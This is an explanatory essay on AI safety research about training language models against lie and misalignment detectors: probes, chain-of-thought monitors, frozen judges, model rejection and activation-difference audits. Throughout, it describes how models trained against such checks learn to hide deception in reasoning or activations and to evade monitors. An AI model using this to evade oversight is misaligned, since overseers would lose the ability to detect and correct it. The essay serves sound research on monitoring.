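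How much the training and held-out detectors differ matters more than how accurate they are on average. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy could tell 100 kinds of lie and each detector catches 80 of them. If their failures are unrelated, the held-out detector catches 16 of the 20 kinds that the training detector misses. If they tend to miss the same kinds, it might catch only 5 of those 20, along with 75 of the other 80. Training then removes the 80 kinds that are penalized, so in this second case the held-out detector catches 25% of the kinds that remain, down from 80% in testing.

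*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) concludes that developers should probably use some detectors in training and keep others out of it, but finds only a few results to guide the choice. A developer could get better evidence by training against one of several detectors and measuring how much worse the others become at catching the misbehaviour that remains.

### A frozen reader for reward and a policy readout for audit

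To apply this design, the water company could have a frozen judge read each report together with the pump logs and reward reports that mention every fault. After training, the company would run a probe for concealed faults on the policy's own activations. The probe might catch an omission that the judge missed.

Because training changes the activations that the probe reads, the company has to keep some known lies for testing, score them on the trained policy and perhaps fit a new probe. It also pays for the judge throughout training. In the nearest experiment, by Prasad and colleagues, probes supplied rewards from a frozen copy and still worked on the trained policy. But those probes had been used in training, so this was not an independent audit.

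Excluding a readout from the reward may not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that models can learn to hide bad behaviour in their reasoning even when the reward depends only on their final output. A model that learns to make its output look safe may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. Because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. Something similar could plausibly happen to activations, but the experiment didn't test that.

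Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' chains of thought to the training signal several times, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One technical error affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A company could make the same kind of mistake with a probe, for example by filtering training data with the probe's scores.

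Routine checks might not reveal the damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers a similar accident at OpenAI involving a grader that scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the grader gave lower rewards only in the rare episodes where the model reasoned about a misaligned goal. The model could learn to stop mentioning that goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and its overall monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff think this is unlikely, but a probe's average accuracy could similarly stay high after the probe has stopped detecting the one kind of deception that matters.

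*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* suggests a variant with a different order. A developer who trains on internals should run evaluations on the version from before that training, publish that version too, and trust the new version no more than the old one. The audit then uses activations from a model that hasn't been trained on a probe reward. The developer has to maintain two models, and the audit can't detect a problem that the last stage of training creates.

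### How much corruption an audit can tolerate

A policy readout may start out much better than a frozen reader and end up worse. The following numbers are invented. A policy writes 1,000 texts, of which 200 are lies, and each reader wrongly flags 1% of the 800 honest ones. If a reader catches a share t of the lies, the share of lies among the texts it doesn't flag is

0.2(1 − t) / (0.2(1 − t) + 0.8 × 0.99)

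| Reader | Lies caught | Lies missed | Lies among unflagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy readout before training | 95% | 10 | 1.2% |
| Policy readout after training | 40% | 120 | 13.2% |
| Frozen reader | 60% | 80 | 9.2% |

Both readers flag the same share of honest texts, so the better one is whichever catches more lies. The company should prefer the policy readout until its catch rate falls below 60%. The policy readout can lose more than a third of its original sensitivity and still be as good as this frozen reader.

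The company might not know whether training has damaged the readout. Suppose the catch rate has fallen to 40% with probability c and is otherwise still 95%. The readout then misses an average share 0.05(1 − c) + 0.6c of the lies, which is less than the frozen reader's 0.4 as long as c is below about 64%. So the policy readout misses fewer lies on average even if damage is somewhat more likely than not. But if the company chooses the readout and training has damaged it, the company would think that 1.2% of the texts it had cleared were lies when 13.2% were.

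It could test the readout on 100 known lies. A readout whose detection rate had fallen to 40% would usually catch between 30 and 50 of them, so the damage would be obvious. The hard part is finding 100 lies like the ones the trained policy would tell.

The company can also run both readers and flag a text if either one responds. If the readers miss lies independently, the pair misses only 4 of the 200 before training and 48 afterwards, in both cases fewer than either reader misses alone. False alarms roughly double, from 8 to 16. But if the damaged readout catches only lies that the frozen reader already catches, the pair still misses 80.

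### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

When an audit finds a problem, the developer can discard the model and train another, or use the detector to train the problem away. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that these two responses are fundamentally different. It compares them to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and who test candidates by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice stops strangers and gives them the test, so whoever succeeds probably speaks French. Bob puts the test on a poster, and the first passer-by looks up the answer.

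In MacDermott's example, 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, one with the intended aims. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, the first one to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test and evading it is easy, the chance probably stays near 10%.

Now take a different set of invented numbers. Suppose that 60% of training runs produce an aligned model, 30% produce a misaligned model that the detector catches, and 10% produce a misaligned model that it misses. The detector never rejects an aligned model. If the developer discards the models it catches and tries again, the share of accepted models that are misaligned is

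10 / (60 + 10) = 14.3%

Training on the detector is better than rejection only if it leaves fewer than 14.3% of models misaligned. To do that, it must make more than six in seven of the detected 30% honest rather than teach them to evade detection. If it taught all of them to evade detection, 40% of models would be misaligned.

This comparison assumes that retries are independent, which is unrealistic because the same developers design every run and use much the same data. In an extreme case, there might be a 60% chance that their approach always works and a 40% chance that it always produces a misaligned model, which the detector catches three times out of four. A single run has the same 60, 30 and 10% chances as before. But if the approach doesn't work, retrying eventually produces a misaligned model that the detector misses, so the developer ends up with a misaligned model 40% of the time,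 as often as if they had trained every caught model to evade the detector. In this case, the developer should have stopped the project after the first caught model.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes the same point about shared causes and sets out the general tradeoff using Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after passing = (P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)) × odds of alignment before the test

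Training on a detector can make the first factor smaller, because more misaligned models pass, but it can also make the second larger. In the invented example, rejection has a first factor of 4 and starting odds of 1.5, which gives odds of 6 to 1. If training on the detector made every model pass, the first factor would be 1, so training would give better odds than rejection only if the starting odds rose above 6 to 1.

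Rejecting models can also be expensive. In the reply's example, each discarded run costs $10 billion. If 60% of models are aligned, as in the earlier example, the developer needs 1.4 runs on average, or about $14 billion. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so the average is 5.6 runs, or $56 billion. Few companies would keep paying that, and they would be more tempted to train on the detector after each failure.

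A detector's findings may shape the next model even if the developer never puts the detector in the reward. Mowshowitz quotes a fable in which Frog blocks gradients from reaching the chain of thought, and Toad points out that there is still selection pressure. OpenAI raised a related concern that fixing only the loopholes a monitor finds might steer the model towards loopholes the monitor can't find, although OpenAI had not seen this happen. MacDermott accepts that people can overfit to a test they use only for selection, but says this is much less of a problem in practice than training on the test.

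A developer may also need a detector for research. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that researchers can use a detector to study ways to prevent or remove misalignment, by iterating or even training against the detector. If they do this on throwaway experimental models, as the reply to MacDermott suggests, they can learn which methods work without training the final model against the detector.

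### Comparing the policy with its original

The designs so far use each reader's score separately. A developer who keeps a frozen copy of the original model can also give both models the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference shows what training has changed, even when nobody has fitted a probe for that change.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 models that other training had altered in known ways. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad medical or financial advice, one had learned to love cats, and others kept a secret word. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model and its original version and averaged the difference in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

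δⱼ = average of (activation in the trained model − activation in the original)

These texts were unrelated to the special training, but the differences still revealed its subject. One method inserts δ into a model and records which words the model predicts next. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the predicted words included "culinary". Another method adds δ to the trained model's activations while it writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model began to write about "cozy cat coffee".

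The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also ask five questions of each model and its original. It identified the general subject or aim for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had no activation results but could ask 50 questions. It scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent. This is unusually strong evidence that reading activations can reveal something that questioning misses.

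It may not carry over to ordinary models. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can do better by always representing cakes a little. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained model's activations that lay along δ with the original model's values. The trained model then predicted its special training data less well and, in two of three cases, ordinary text better. Adding 4,000 general web texts to 40,000 special ones greatly reduced the traces. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged more than 2 points, though some models also learned the false facts less well. The kind of broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

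This is also a reason to be cautious about the model organisms used to test lie detectors. If narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, those models may be easier to audit than a policy that learned a bad behavior during varied training.

The comparison needs no labelled lies and requires little beyond storing the original and running both models. Training can change the trained policy's half of the difference, which is a policy readout, but not the original's half. Training on the difference would therefore reward the policy for removing the traces. Even when the method works, it shows what a model learned about, not whether the model is lying. The water company might compare the two models on random web text and find only that its policy had learned about pumps.

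The company would learn more by giving the two models a report that hides a fault, with the logs attached, and comparing a probe's scores on them, as Wong and colleagues did to measure drift. If the policy's score is much lower, a newly fitted probe may show that the policy still encodes the fault. If the new probe also fails, the company still can't tell whether the policy encodes the fault, since a different type of probe might detect it.

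### Rewarding desires without changing beliefs

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that training today's language models directly on internal readouts is almost certainly a bad idea. But he thinks the human brain does something similar more successfully. People can feel bad because they believe that a friend they can't see is suffering. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular beliefs, much as a probe responds to activations.

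Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong. Desires assign a value to each thought or plan, and rewards change those values. In an AI built this way, a probe would read the belief part and help set the reward, and the reward would change only the desire part. The probe's score would therefore create no gradient that directly changes the activations the probe reads.

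This goes further than leaving the gradient out of a probe reward. In an ordinary network, reinforcing one answer changes weights that also produce the activations for other answers, which is how a detached probe can fail. If the reward changes only the desire weights, and the activations the probe reads don't depend on those weights, the reward can't change the probe's score on a fixed text in that way. It can still change which texts the policy writes and which plans it chooses.

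In a correction on 13 February 2026, Byrnes wrote that his original statement was too simple. The belief part might already contain two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers the probe. The reward doesn't create the plan that evades the probe, but if the system happens to try that plan and earns a reward, training will make it more likely to do so again. A plan that only partly evades the probe could also earn some reward, so the system might reach full evasion in small steps. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than ordinary training on internals, because the reward can't directly restructure the belief part.

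A system's desires also affect its beliefs more slowly, by changing what it does and pays attention to, and therefore the experience its beliefs are based on. Byrnes thinks this happens in people, who can learn to steer their attention away from whatever sets off an unpleasant social reaction. They still understand that someone is angry, but the understanding no longer triggers the reaction. An AI could likewise keep an accurate belief while a probe stops detecting it.

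Today's language models have no separate parts for beliefs and desires. A commenter suggested creating them with gradient routing, a method that controls which weights a training signal can change. It isn't clear whether a network can be divided this way without becoming less capable, whether the division has to start when the model is first trained, or whether training would still produce the same evasion by a less direct route.

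A developer could already build a crude version by freezing a network's lower layers, placing the probe at the top of them, and letting the reward change only the layers above. The probe's score for a given text would then never change. But it would be the same score that a frozen copy would give, so the probe could not detect knowledge or plans that training had put in the upper layers. In Byrnes's design, the belief part would keep learning from its predictions. It could learn that error code E7 means a failing bearing, which a frozen copy can't. That learning would make the activations drift, so the developer would have to refit the probe periodically. Refitting should be less dangerous here than Nanda fears in ordinary training, because the reward could not directly push the beliefs towards an encoding that probes can't read.
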